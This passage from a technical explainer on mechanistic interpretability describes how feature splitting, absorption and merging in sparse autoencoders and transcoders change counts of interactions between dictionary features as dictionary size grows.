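# How counts of interactions between dictionary features depend on dictionary size

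## What are dictionary features, and what counts as an interaction between them?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the mechanisms inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Much of the mechanistic interpretability work surveyed in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has two steps. Researchers first break the network's internal activity into features, each ideally active on a recognisable kind of text, and then work out how the features affect one another. The set of features is called a dictionary. Researchers choose its size, and a larger dictionary often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature.

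The number of interactions can change with dictionary size even when the network stays the same. Suppose a small dictionary has a "mathematics" feature, active on mathematical text, and a "say theorem" feature, which raises the probability that the next word is "theorem". The mathematics feature contributes to the activation of the "say theorem" feature, which counts as one interaction. A larger dictionary trained on the same network might split "mathematics" into "algebra" and "geometry", and "say theorem" into one feature for "theorem" after a mathematician's name and another for "theorem" at the start of a formal statement. There may now be four interactions, because each of the two subject features can contribute to each of the two "theorem" features.

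Something close to this happens in practice. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature active on all twelve. The features also seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew.

The count matters because some researchers hope to establish that a model is safe by listing all its features and checking them. This plan goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), and *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) returned to it. Features act together, so a full check must also cover their combinations, and the number of combinations determines whether the check is feasible.

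### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector through attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on one token at a time. An activation vector is the list of numbers at one place in the network for one token.

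Looking at activations one neuron at a time rarely helps. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, and each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space that may involve many neurons. With more directions than dimensions, some directions must overlap.

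A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that researchers train to find such directions. Each of its n features has an encoder direction eᵢ and a decoder direction dᵢ. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder rebuilds x from the active ones:

aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

The dot is the inner product (multiply matching entries, then add), ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and bᵢ and c are constants. Training reduces both the error between x and x̂ and a penalty on feature activity. A heavier penalty leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

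The size of a dictionary, also called its width, is the number of features it contains, written n. L0 is the average number of features active on one token, and it is far smaller than n in any useful dictionary.

The network does not determine the dictionary size n. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same layer of 512 neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, therefore treat n as a setting that the researcher chooses, distinct from the unknown number of features in the network. They call the learned features "latents", partly to keep the two ideas apart, and cite a warning from the Gemma Scope team, which released an open collection of dictionaries, that learning 30 million features would not establish that the model has 30 million. The plan of checking every feature needs a firmer basis than a list whose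 length the researcher chooses. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that the plan implies a strong hypothesis about what features are, and that the strong versions of such hypotheses are probably untrue.

### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation vector, but studying interactions also requires knowing how activity in one layer leads to activity in the next. The MLP makes this difficult because its neurons are nonlinear, so the effect of a feature before the MLP on a feature after it depends on the rest of the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one prompt may show that this feature helps activate a later one, but it doesn't show whether a feature for English surnames would do the same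 on other prompts, or whether the Polish feature ever fires without the later one firing.

The proposed remedy is the transcoder, which uses the same two equations as a sparse autoencoder, but its decoder has to approximate the MLP's output instead of reconstructing the MLP's input. Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder, and the direct path from one layer's features to the next layer's becomes plain addition in the residual stream.

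A cross-layer transcoder goes further. Each feature still takes its input at a single layer, but it has a separate decoder direction for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If dᵢ(ℓ) is the direction that feature i contributes at layer ℓ, then:

aᵢ = JumpReLU(eᵢ · x), with x taken from the residual stream at the feature's own layer

ŷ(ℓ) = the sum of aᵢdᵢ(ℓ) over all features i from layer ℓ or earlier

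Here ŷ(ℓ) is the approximation to the MLP's output at layer ℓ, and JumpReLU sets values up to a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. The cross-layer design is meant to avoid duplicate features. Ameisen and colleagues tested a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia. With one transcoder per layer, they found a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at the first layer. The count therefore depends on the type of dictionary as well as its size.

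The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features and an L0 of 88. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features and an L0 of 235. Publicly available dictionaries can be much smaller. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines two cross-layer transcoders, each with roughly half a million features in total. One has 32,768 features in each of 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, and the other has 16,384 in each of 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B.

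### Connections, edges and joint effects

Papers use "interaction" for at least three different things, and a count of one says little about a count of another.

A connection is a fixed weight from a feature s to a feature t in a later layer. It is the inner product of the decoder direction of s with the encoder direction of t:

Vₛₜ = dₛ · eₜ

In a cross-layer transcoder, dₛ is the sum of the decoder directions of s for every layer from its own up to the one just before t's. Suppose "mathematics" has the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "say theorem" has the encoder direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.9). The connection is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7. The calculation doesn't use a prompt, so some papers call the connection a virtual or global weight. Ameisen and colleagues found some connections that make obvious sense, such as those from features for adding 6 and 9, or 7 and 8, to features for saying a number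 that ends in 5.

An edge belongs to one prompt. It is the contribution that an active feature makes to another active feature there, and along the direct path it is simply the activation times the connection:

Aₛₜ = aₛ × Vₛₜ

If the mathematics feature has an activation of 4 on a sentence about prime numbers, its edge into "say theorem" is 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. On a soup recipe, its activation is 0, so there is no edge, though the connection is still 0.7. Many pairs of features have a connection but no edge on nearly all text, and some are never active together, yet can have a large connection.

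Shi and colleagues point out that the fixed factor in an edge is a property of the transcoder, and describes the model only as far as the transcoder approximates the MLP well. Information also travels through attention heads, so the full formula in *Circuit Tracing* replaces Vₛₜ with a weight that includes those paths, with the attention patterns held at their values on that prompt. Edges can therefore run between different tokens, and can exist where the direct connection is zero. The formula leaves out how features combine to produce the attention patterns. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, lists a follow-up from July 2025 that adds this.

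A joint effect concerns two or more features and some outcome that they influence, such as the activation of a later feature or the score of a possible next word. For two features A and B and an outcome g, it is the effect of both, minus the effect of each alone, plus the outcome with neither:

J = g(A and B) − g(A) − g(B) + g(neither)

Suppose that "mathematics" and a second feature, "formal statement", have edges of 2.8 and 2 into "say theorem", and that the constant bᵢ of "say theorem" is zero. Its activation is then 4.8 with both features present, 2.8 with only "mathematics", 2 with only "formal statement", and 0 with neither. The joint effect is 4.8 − 2.8 − 2 + 0 = 0, even though both features have edges into "say theorem".

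If the constant is −3 instead, neither "mathematics" nor "formal statement" can activate "say theorem" alone, but together they produce an activation of 1.8. The joint effect is now 1.8, although the two input contributions have not changed. The two features also don't need a connection to each other, and they cannot have one if they are in the same layer.

For three features, the formula takes the outcome with all three, subtracts the outcome with each pair, adds the outcome with each single feature, and subtracts the outcome with none. The signs keep alternating for larger groups, and the number of distinct features involved is the order of the joint effect. *PolySAE* (2026), which builds products of features into the decoder, gives an example of order two in which "coffee" and "star" together pick out contexts about Starbucks, which neither feature would suggest by itself.

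Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured such interactions in ordinary models. They took the 16 most active features on each prompt, removed subsets of them while holding the rest of the activation vector fixed, and recorded behaviours such as subject-verb agreement. They sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, then calculated how much of the variation in behaviour the sum of the features' individual effects failed to explain. Some variation remained unexplained in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, though often not much. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was about 2%.

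In a control experiment that matters more for counting, Ma and colleagues replaced the learned features with rotated directions that span the same space, and the unexplained share in that case rose to about 12%. Only the directions had changed, while the network and the part of the activation vector under study stayed the same. The strength of joint effects therefore depends partly on how the activations are divided up, whatever the size of the dictionary. It also depends on the network. Ma and colleagues prove that no joint effects appear if the rest of the network acts as a linear function plus a constant on the activations tested.

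### How many interactions there could be

A set of n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. Doubling a large dictionary gives about four times as many pairs and eight times as many triples. The table applies both formulas to the largest dictionaries in *Circuit Tracing*, first with n as the total number of features and then with n as the average number active on a token.

| Set of features | Number | Pairs | Triples |
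|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dictionary, 18-layer model | 10 million | 5 × 10¹³ | 1.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Active on a token, 18-layer model | 88 | 3,828 | 109,736 |
| Whole dictionary, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 4.5 × 10²¹ |
| Active on a token, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 235 | 27,495 | 2,135,445 |

The whole-dictionary pair counts depend on dictionary size. They are fairly close upper bounds on the number of connections, since only pairs within a single layer are excluded. For the 18-layer model, that is about one pair in seventeen if the features are spread evenly over the 17 layers that the dictionary covers. The counts could also become much larger. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, worry that dictionaries will ultimately need billions of features, and a billion features make 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs.

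The per-token figures depend on L0, which doesn't necessarily rise with dictionary size. In the 18-layer model, L0 stayed roughly flat as the dictionary grew when the sparsity penalty was held constant. In Claude 3.5 Haiku it would have risen, so Ameisen and colleagues raised the penalty for larger dictionaries. The smaller figures therefore also depend partly on the researchers' settings.

These pair counts are also on the low side. Tokens differ in how many features they activate, and because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of features, the average number of pairs per token is higher than the number calculated from the average feature count. The counts also leave out edges between tokens. Ten tokens with 88 active features each have 880 active features and 386,760 pairs in total, though not every pair can have an edge. Inactive features can matter too. In Claude 3.5 Haiku,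 features for known people and things suppress "can't answer" features, so part of the explanation for an answer is a feature that is not active.

### Why every count needs a threshold

All these figures are numbers of possible interactions. Counting actual interactions requires a threshold for how large an interaction must be. Hardly any are exactly zero, because two directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions almost always have some small inner product. Without a threshold, nearly every pair of features in different layers would count as connected, and the count would depend almost entirely on dictionary size.

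*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* looked for a natural gap between real connections and noise in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. Written out as separate connections between tokens, positions, outputs and the 4,096 features of a transcoder, the model has about 331 million weights. The study estimated how much the model's output would change without each one. In a detailed example, the weights from a single token to the possible next tokens, these estimates ranged over ten orders of magnitude with no gap. Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70% of the weights increased the loss (the model's average prediction error) by 0.01 nats, and removing 85% increased it by 0.1 nats. The data give no reason to prefer one tolerance over the other, so the model could be said to have about 99 million connections, if one accepts the smaller increase,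 or about 50 million, if one accepts the larger.

The count also depends on whether the threshold applies to the size of a weight or to its effect on the output. In the same model, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any possible next token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight's effect on the output is around a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from "IN". It is an interference weight, which exists because features share dimensions and does nothing useful for the network. Olah and colleagues show in toy models that useful weights and interference weights can overlap in size, so a threshold on size alone can keep some interference weights and remove some useful ones.

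The number of edges also depends on the choice of thresholds. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph for each prompt, keeping the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output and then the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. They call these thresholds arbitrary. For one prompt about an acronym, with the network and dictionary unchanged, the graph has 27 nodes at a node threshold of 70%, 55 at the default of 80%, and 236 at 95%.

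## What happens to features when the dictionary is made larger?

When researchers train two dictionaries on the same activations, one several times larger than the other, the larger one does not contain all the smaller one's features plus some extras. This makes interaction counts harder to compare, because the smaller dictionary's count is not part of the larger one's. Five things can happen to the features, often several at once.

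| Change | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| A feature persists | "with" | "with" |
| A feature splits | base64 text | letters in base64; digits in base64; base64 that encodes ordinary text |
| Features combine | "blue"; "square" | "blue square" |
| Narrow features absorb part of a general one | begins with "a" | begins with "a", but mostly silent on "ab", "ap" and "as"; separate features for those three |
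| A new feature appears | nothing similar | "make sure" |

The colour and shape example is invented. The others come from trained dictionaries.

### One base64 feature becomes three

Bricken and colleagues described splitting in a one-layer language model. Their smallest dictionary, with 512 features, had a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. It seemed to be active on every token of such strings. A dictionary of 4,096 features had three, which together covered about the same tokens. One was active mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text, which the researchers found only after decoding the strings. A dictionary of 16,384 features had many more base64 features.

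The children differ in which next tokens they make more likely, as well as in when they are active. The digit feature and the letter feature raise the probability of largely the same tokens, except that the digit feature gives much less weight to digits. Bricken and colleagues think this is because the tokenizer would have combined two neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit rarely follows a single-digit token. Other splits show similar differences. For example, a feature for "the" in mathematical writing raises the probability of general words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower one for machine learning raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier".

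From cases of feature splitting, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that dictionary learning would return some idealised set of features if dictionary size were unlimited. Many of these features would form tight clusters with nearly the same direction, because they have nearly the same effect on the network's output. A dictionary with too few features would return roughly one per cluster, describing the same features less precisely. If this is right, a small dictionary summarises a large one, and finding the correct number of features matters less than it seems to. Bricken and colleagues also raised the possibility that some of what a network represents varies continuously, with no unique description as a finite list of features. This would undermine the conjecture and could explain why splitting continues.

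The conjecture assumes that the children were in the network all along. Shi and colleagues point out that a split can improve a dictionary's score on its training objective even when the activations contain no finer features to recover. Testing whether the children have distinct causal roles in the network would distinguish the two cases. They found no study establishing such roles for the children of a split reported in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI.

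### Why splitting lowers the training loss

The training objective is a reason to expect features to split, whatever the network is like. In a standard sparse autoencoder, the penalty in the loss is proportional to the sum of the activations. Decoder directions are kept at length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations.

Suppose a network adds a vector m to its activations on all mathematical text, a further vector a on algebra, and a further vector g on geometry. All three have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. On algebra the activation vector is m + a, and a dictionary can reconstruct it in two ways:

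A general feature and a specific one: m + a = 1 × m + 1 × a, with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2

One narrow feature: m + a = 1.41 × d, where d = (m + a)/1.41, with a penalty of 1.41

Both reconstructions are exact, but using the narrow feature lowers the sparsity penalty by 29% and leaves one feature active instead of two. The same is true for geometry, so two narrow features can replace three. The dictionary then has no feature for mathematics in general, although the network still adds m on every piece of mathematical text.

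If a dictionary has room for only one feature on mathematics, the best direction for it is m plus some of a and some of g. That feature is active on all mathematical text but reconstructs none of it exactly. Shi and colleagues use the term "hedging" for this merging of correlated components in a dictionary with too few features. The small dictionary's "mathematics" feature may therefore depend on dictionary size as much as the "algebra" and "geometry" features that replace it in a larger one.

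In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives a much more general version of the argument. If a dictionary minimises the error plus this penalty, it cannot contain one feature that is active only while another is active, unless the two have the same direction. For example, it cannot contain both a "labrador" feature and a "dog" feature that is active on every labrador. The proof covers an idealised dictionary with no limits on its encoder, but in an ordinary sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small, none of the about 14 million pairs among 3,700 of its more active features violated the pairwise condition on the kind of text used in training. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for example, a feature for French loanwords became so widely active that it was active whenever a certain grammatical feature was.

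So the absence of a general feature from a large dictionary is weak evidence that the network has none. The result also makes the conjecture about an unlimited dictionary less attractive. Whenever two features with different directions are active together, a single feature pointing along the resulting activation vector gives the same reconstruction at a lower penalty. Dorrell shows that if there is always room for another feature, this can continue until every data point has its own feature. Such a set is nothing like the idealised features Bricken and colleagues had in mind, though practical dictionaries are far too small to reach it.

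Transcoders can also split features, which matters because much of the work on interactions uses them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, compared transcoders with their own method, which divides a network's parameters instead of its activations. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, they found more splitting in both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders than in the parts their method produced.

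### When narrow features leave gaps in a general one

Suppose some mathematical text is about neither algebra nor geometry. The dictionary needs a feature along m to reconstruct it. The sparsest arrangement keeps that feature inactive on algebra and geometry, where the narrow features already include m. Its strongest examples will make it look like a "mathematics" feature despite these gaps. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this effect "feature absorption". Dorrell regards it as ordinary splitting in which one of the children is "none of the others".

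Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the penalty in a simple case. They take a general direction f₁ and a specific direction f₂ that occurs only when f₁ does, and use δ, between 0 and 1, to measure how much of f₁ has moved into the specific feature. When both directions are present, the general feature has activation 1 − δ and the specific one has activation 1, so the penalty is proportional to 2 − δ. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so the loss is lowest at δ = 1, where the general feature is inactive when both directions are present.

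Shi and colleagues caution that the proof compares only dictionaries within this one family, so it doesn't show that the best dictionary overall absorbs anything. The proof also doesn't limit the length of decoder directions, but a limit makes little difference. With lengths fixed at 1, the specific feature's activation becomes √(1 + δ²), and the total still falls, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1, as in the mathematics example.

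Absorption can occur even when a dictionary has enough features. Chanin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with four features on artificial data made from four directions. When the directions occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one direction occurred only alongside another, the feature for the more general direction did not activate on inputs containing both.

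To find absorption in a real model, "A is for Absorption" tested a property with a known answer for every token, the first letter of a word. The paper gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and examined features at the word in question. One dictionary of about 16,000 features in layer 3 had a feature that appeared to mean "starts with S", but on the word "short" it was inactive and a feature for that word was active instead. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. Removing it no longer had a significant effect once the "starts with S" component was taken out of its direction, so the feature had been supplying the first letter through that component.

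Their general procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the first letter from the activations.
2. Find the features that track the letter. Start with the best single feature and add another if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both for false alarms and for missed cases.)
3. Collect words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these features are silent.
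4. Estimate how much each active feature contributes to the model's answer on those words. Count a case as absorption if the top feature's effect exceeds the next one's by at least 1.0, measured in the model's output scores, and if its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

Cosine similarity is the inner product of two directions after both are scaled to length 1, so it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The second step also detects ordinary splits. In one dictionary, for example, the letter L had one feature for capitals and another for lower case, and a user could easily find both. Absorbed cases are harder to find because they can be spread over many features for particular words.

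The absorption rate is the number of absorbed cases divided by the number of words that the probe gets right. It was higher in dictionaries of about 65,000 features than in those of about 16,000, and higher in dictionaries with a lower L0. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including some for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. They chose the thresholds by inspecting cases. They consider the rates an underestimate because the procedure misses words where the general feature is weakly active or where several features share the absorption. The procedure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the first letter to a later token.

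The comparison between widths doesn't show that absorption must keep growing. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) followed a "begins with a" feature through dictionaries trained on a Gemini embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. The table gives the share of each group's inputs on which the feature was active.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
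|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 features, separate features had taken over most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" cases. At 131,072, those narrow features remained, but the general feature was active on nearly everything again. Peng and colleagues had predicted this recovery. On their account, a dictionary with room for one pet feature will learn "pet", one with room for two will learn "dog" and "cat", and one with room for three can learn all three.

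The limit on active features also rose with dictionary size, from 32 per text in the dictionary of 2,048 features to 128 in the one of 131,072. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest, the dip disappeared. In this example, the gaps therefore seem to come mainly from too low a limit on active features.

This also helps to explain how Peng and colleagues can expect general features to return even though Dorrell proves that they can't coexist with their more specific children. Dorrell's objective penalizes every unit of activity, so merging two features that occur together always lowers the penalty. Peng and colleagues fix the number of features that may be active, and assume that this number is large enough for the general and the specific feature to be used together. Fixing the number doesn't prevent absorption if the number is too low,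 and Chanin and colleagues did find absorption in dictionaries of this kind.

### Telling new features from old ones

Splitting and absorption rearrange information that the smaller dictionary already had, but a larger dictionary can also add information that the smaller one lacked. Bussmann and Leask devised a way to separate these two effects in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, and Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed it further in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 features, on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, then moved features from one dictionary to another.

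One way to test what a larger dictionary adds is to insert one of its features into a smaller dictionary. If the reconstruction error falls, the feature has added information the smaller dictionary lacked, and it is called a novel feature. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so the feature is called a reconstruction feature. Testing every combination of features would take too long, so in practice features are classified as novel if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with that of every feature in the smaller dictionary.

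Bussmann and Leask checked the shortcut against the test for all 1,536 features of the second-smallest dictionary, inserting each one into the 768-feature dictionary.

| Class by cosine similarity | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657 features) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879 features) | 281 | 598 |

The shortcut works well for novel features, since 96% of them lower the error. It is much less reliable for reconstruction features, because about a third of them also lower the error. Under this classification, 43% of the larger dictionary's features are novel, though the post's summary gives about 35%. Adding all 657 novel features to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%.

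The feature for "make sure" is one of the novel ones. Its closest match in the smaller dictionary is a feature for words like "suggest" and "note", with a cosine similarity of only 0.35. The smaller dictionary also reconstructs text with "make sure" especially badly. Its error is 0.59 higher where the feature is active than where it isn't, compared with 0.29 for the larger dictionary. By contrast, both dictionaries have a feature for the word "with", and the two have a similarity of 0.99.

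This kind of persistence also occurs in models other than GPT-2. Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, compared dictionaries of 2,048 and 8,192 features for a model that writes chemical structures. In early layers, the best matches between the two dictionaries had an average similarity above 0.92. Matches were weaker in deeper layers, where Varadi and colleagues suspect that broad features had split. Peng and colleagues found many features that persist in dictionaries of up to 131,072 features.

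Reconstruction features can't simply be added to the small dictionary, but they can replace similar features in it. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of features, one from each dictionary, whose similarity exceeded the threshold. They then exchanged each connected group as a unit, replacing the small dictionary's members with the large dictionary's. Most exchanges, made individually, raised the error, but nearly all lowered L0. The penalty argument predicts this, since a split reduces activity without having to add information. The researchers could move from one dictionary to the next in small steps by adding the novel features first and then making the exchanges.

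As the dictionary grew 128-fold from the smallest size to the largest, the mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 rose only from 35 to 44. Most of the added features are therefore inactive on any given token. The same method worked on two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 features, though the best threshold was 0.4 instead of 0.7.

### Features with more than one parent

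Some of the connected groups contained a feature from the larger dictionary that was similar to several features from the smaller one. Splitting alone would not produce this. Leask and colleagues explain it with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates both "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. This lowers the penalty, for the same reason as before, even if colour and shape are independent in the data and in the network.

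If large-dictionary features are combinations, it should be possible to decompose them. To try this, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder that takes another dictionary's decoder directions as input instead of the network's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary, with 2,304 meta-features, of which about four were active on each direction. The direction for "Albert Einstein" decomposed into meta-features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E, and the one for "Android operating system" into meta-features for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

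To test whether such descriptions were informative, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five candidates. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-feature's direction with its nearest match from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the decompositions became only slightly less accurate.

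These results are good evidence that many features in a large dictionary overlap with several from a small one, but weaker evidence that the small dictionary's features are the basic parts. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, which left much of what distinguishes each direction unexplained. Features from a small dictionary can also be decomposed into features from a large one. Peng and colleagues took a feature for "transform" from a dictionary of 4,096 features and wrote its direction as a mixture of features from a dictionary of 131,072, including separate ones for the Transformers films and toys, electrical transformers and mathematical transformations. In this case the large dictionary seems to have the simpler parts. Being able to write one direction as a sum of others doesn't show which of them the network uses.

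Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to give a unique and complete set of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task. The evidence for incompleteness seems strong, since adding novel features measurably improves the small dictionaries. It is still unclear whether a different training objective or better sparsity settings would produce indivisible features. One attempt to find out uses hierarchical dictionaries, which are designed to contain both general and specific features.

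### Which features are the children?

To study how splitting changes an interaction count, we have to decide which features in the larger dictionary descend from which features in the smaller one. Bricken and colleagues found that these relationships are "more complex than a tree", with features both splitting and merging from one size to the next. In the example of colours and shapes, each of the six original features has three children. Adding these up gives 18, but the larger dictionary has only nine features, because each child has two parents and is counted twice. "The children of a feature" therefore means little without a matching rule, and every rule in use has known failures.

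Similarity of decoder directions takes the least compute to measure. It compares what features add to the reconstruction and requires no text. But a genuine child need not point in nearly the same direction as its parent. If the small dictionary's "mathematics" feature points along m, its cosine similarity to the narrow algebra feature from earlier is 0.71, which just passes a threshold of 0.7. If a were twice as long as m, the similarity would be 0.45, and the algebra feature would count as novel. A feature that combines three perpendicular parts of equal length has a similarity of only 0.58 to each, so it would appear to have no parents. Lowering the threshold would admit such cases, but also more accidental matches.

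Absorption is a bigger problem for this rule. The "short" feature in Gemma 2 2B has a cosine similarity of 0.12 to the probe's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's. But it is about five times as active on the word, which makes up for the low similarity. Any reasonable threshold on cosine similarity would miss the relationship, even though removing the feature shows that the model's answer depends on it.

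The main alternative is to measure co-firing, the tendency of features to be active on the same tokens. Bricken and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between two features' activations, first on the tokens where one feature is active and then on the tokens where the other is, and kept the larger result. A narrow child feature can therefore score as similar to a broad parent even though the parent is usually active without it. They linked pairs that scored above about 0.4, a threshold they chose partly to keep the graph small enough to draw.

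This rule has the opposite weakness. A feature that is active on nearly all text is active wherever any narrow feature is, so it can look like the parent of many narrow features. The rule can also miss real families. One small-dictionary feature was active on every token "P" at the start of a word, and larger dictionaries had many "P" features for different contexts, but Bricken and colleagues found these by hand, not with their similarity measure. Within a single dictionary, absorption can also keep co-firing from revealing families, because it makes the general feature inactive exactly where the narrow one is active.

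The choice between the two rules matters less for closely related features. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features, decoder similarity and activation similarity agreed well for pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.5. Distant children, combinations of several parts and absorbed cases tend to fall below that level, and these cases make it hard to decide which features belong to the family.

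Peng and colleagues match features one to one, using either decoder similarity or the correlation between activations, with a threshold of 0.7. This is reasonable for finding features that persist, but it cannot count children, since each feature gets at most one partner. It can also mistake a split for persistence. If "mathematics" has split into "algebra" and "geometry", and both pass the threshold, a matching that pairs as many features as possible may pair "mathematics" with "algebra" and count it as having persisted. Peng and colleagues therefore also report a stricter version, which keeps a pair only if neither feature has another candidate, and so would leave "mathematics" unmatched.

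Chanin and colleagues start from a labelled property and look for the features that carry it, so they don't need to compare dictionaries. This method can find both split and absorbed cases, which they check by their effect on the model. But it needs the label in advance, so it can't trace the descendants of every feature in a dictionary.

Even a correct list of a feature's children doesn't show how often they are active together, which affects the count of interactions. In the discussion under Bussmann and Leask's post, a reader asked whether the children of a split are alternatives, with only one active at a time, or are usually active in mixtures, as red, green and blue are in a colour. The reply described a weekday feature in the dictionary of 768 that had split, in the dictionary of 49,152, into features for individual days and some that covered several days. The old direction was close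 to the average of the single-day ones. That shows how the directions are related, but not how often two of the features are active together. A split into alternatives adds connections to the dictionary without adding edges on a given token, while a split into features that are active in mixtures can add both.

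## How many interactions does one interaction become when features split?

Suppose feature A connects to feature B in a small dictionary, and a larger dictionary has *a* children of A and *b* children of B. The one connection may become as many as *ab* connections. The number of edges on a particular token may grow just as much, but it may also stay at one or fall. The multiplication rules below follow from the definitions of connection and edge, not from measurements, and they assume that the children have already been identified.

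### Connections between the children

Under full inheritance, every child of A connects to every child of B, which makes ab connections. In the example of two subject features and two "theorem" features, one connection became four in this way.

There is some reason to expect this, because a child's decoder direction often contains much of its parent's. The earlier network has three perpendicular vectors of length 1: m for mathematics in general, one for algebra and one for geometry. The last two are called u and v here, because a and b stand for numbers of children. Suppose the encoder direction of "say theorem" has an inner product of 0.7 with m and zero with u and v.

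- Small dictionary: "mathematics" points along m and has an activation of 1. Its connection to "say theorem" is 0.7 and its edge is 1 × 0.7 = 0.7.
- Large dictionary: "algebra" points along (m + u)/1.41 and has an activation of 1.41. Its connection is 0.7/1.41 = 0.5 and its edge is 1.41 × 0.5 = 0.7.

The same holds for "geometry", so both child features inherit the connection. Each inherited connection is 29% weaker than the original, but the edge on any piece of algebra or geometry is as strong as before.

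If "say theorem" also splits, into one feature for theorems in algebra and one for theorems in geometry, and their encoder directions lie along u and v, then "algebra" has a connection of 0.71 to the first and none to the second. Each source child then connects only to its matching target child. With s children on each side, this matched inheritance gives s connections instead of s².

Many real splits probably fall between the two. Suppose the new encoder directions are m + u and m + v, so that each target child responds both to mathematics in general and to its own subject. The matching connections are then 1.41 and the mismatched ones 0.71. In the same dictionary, a threshold of 1 gives two connections and a threshold of 0.5 gives four. Whether inheritance looks full or matched can therefore depend on the threshold.

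### Edges between the children

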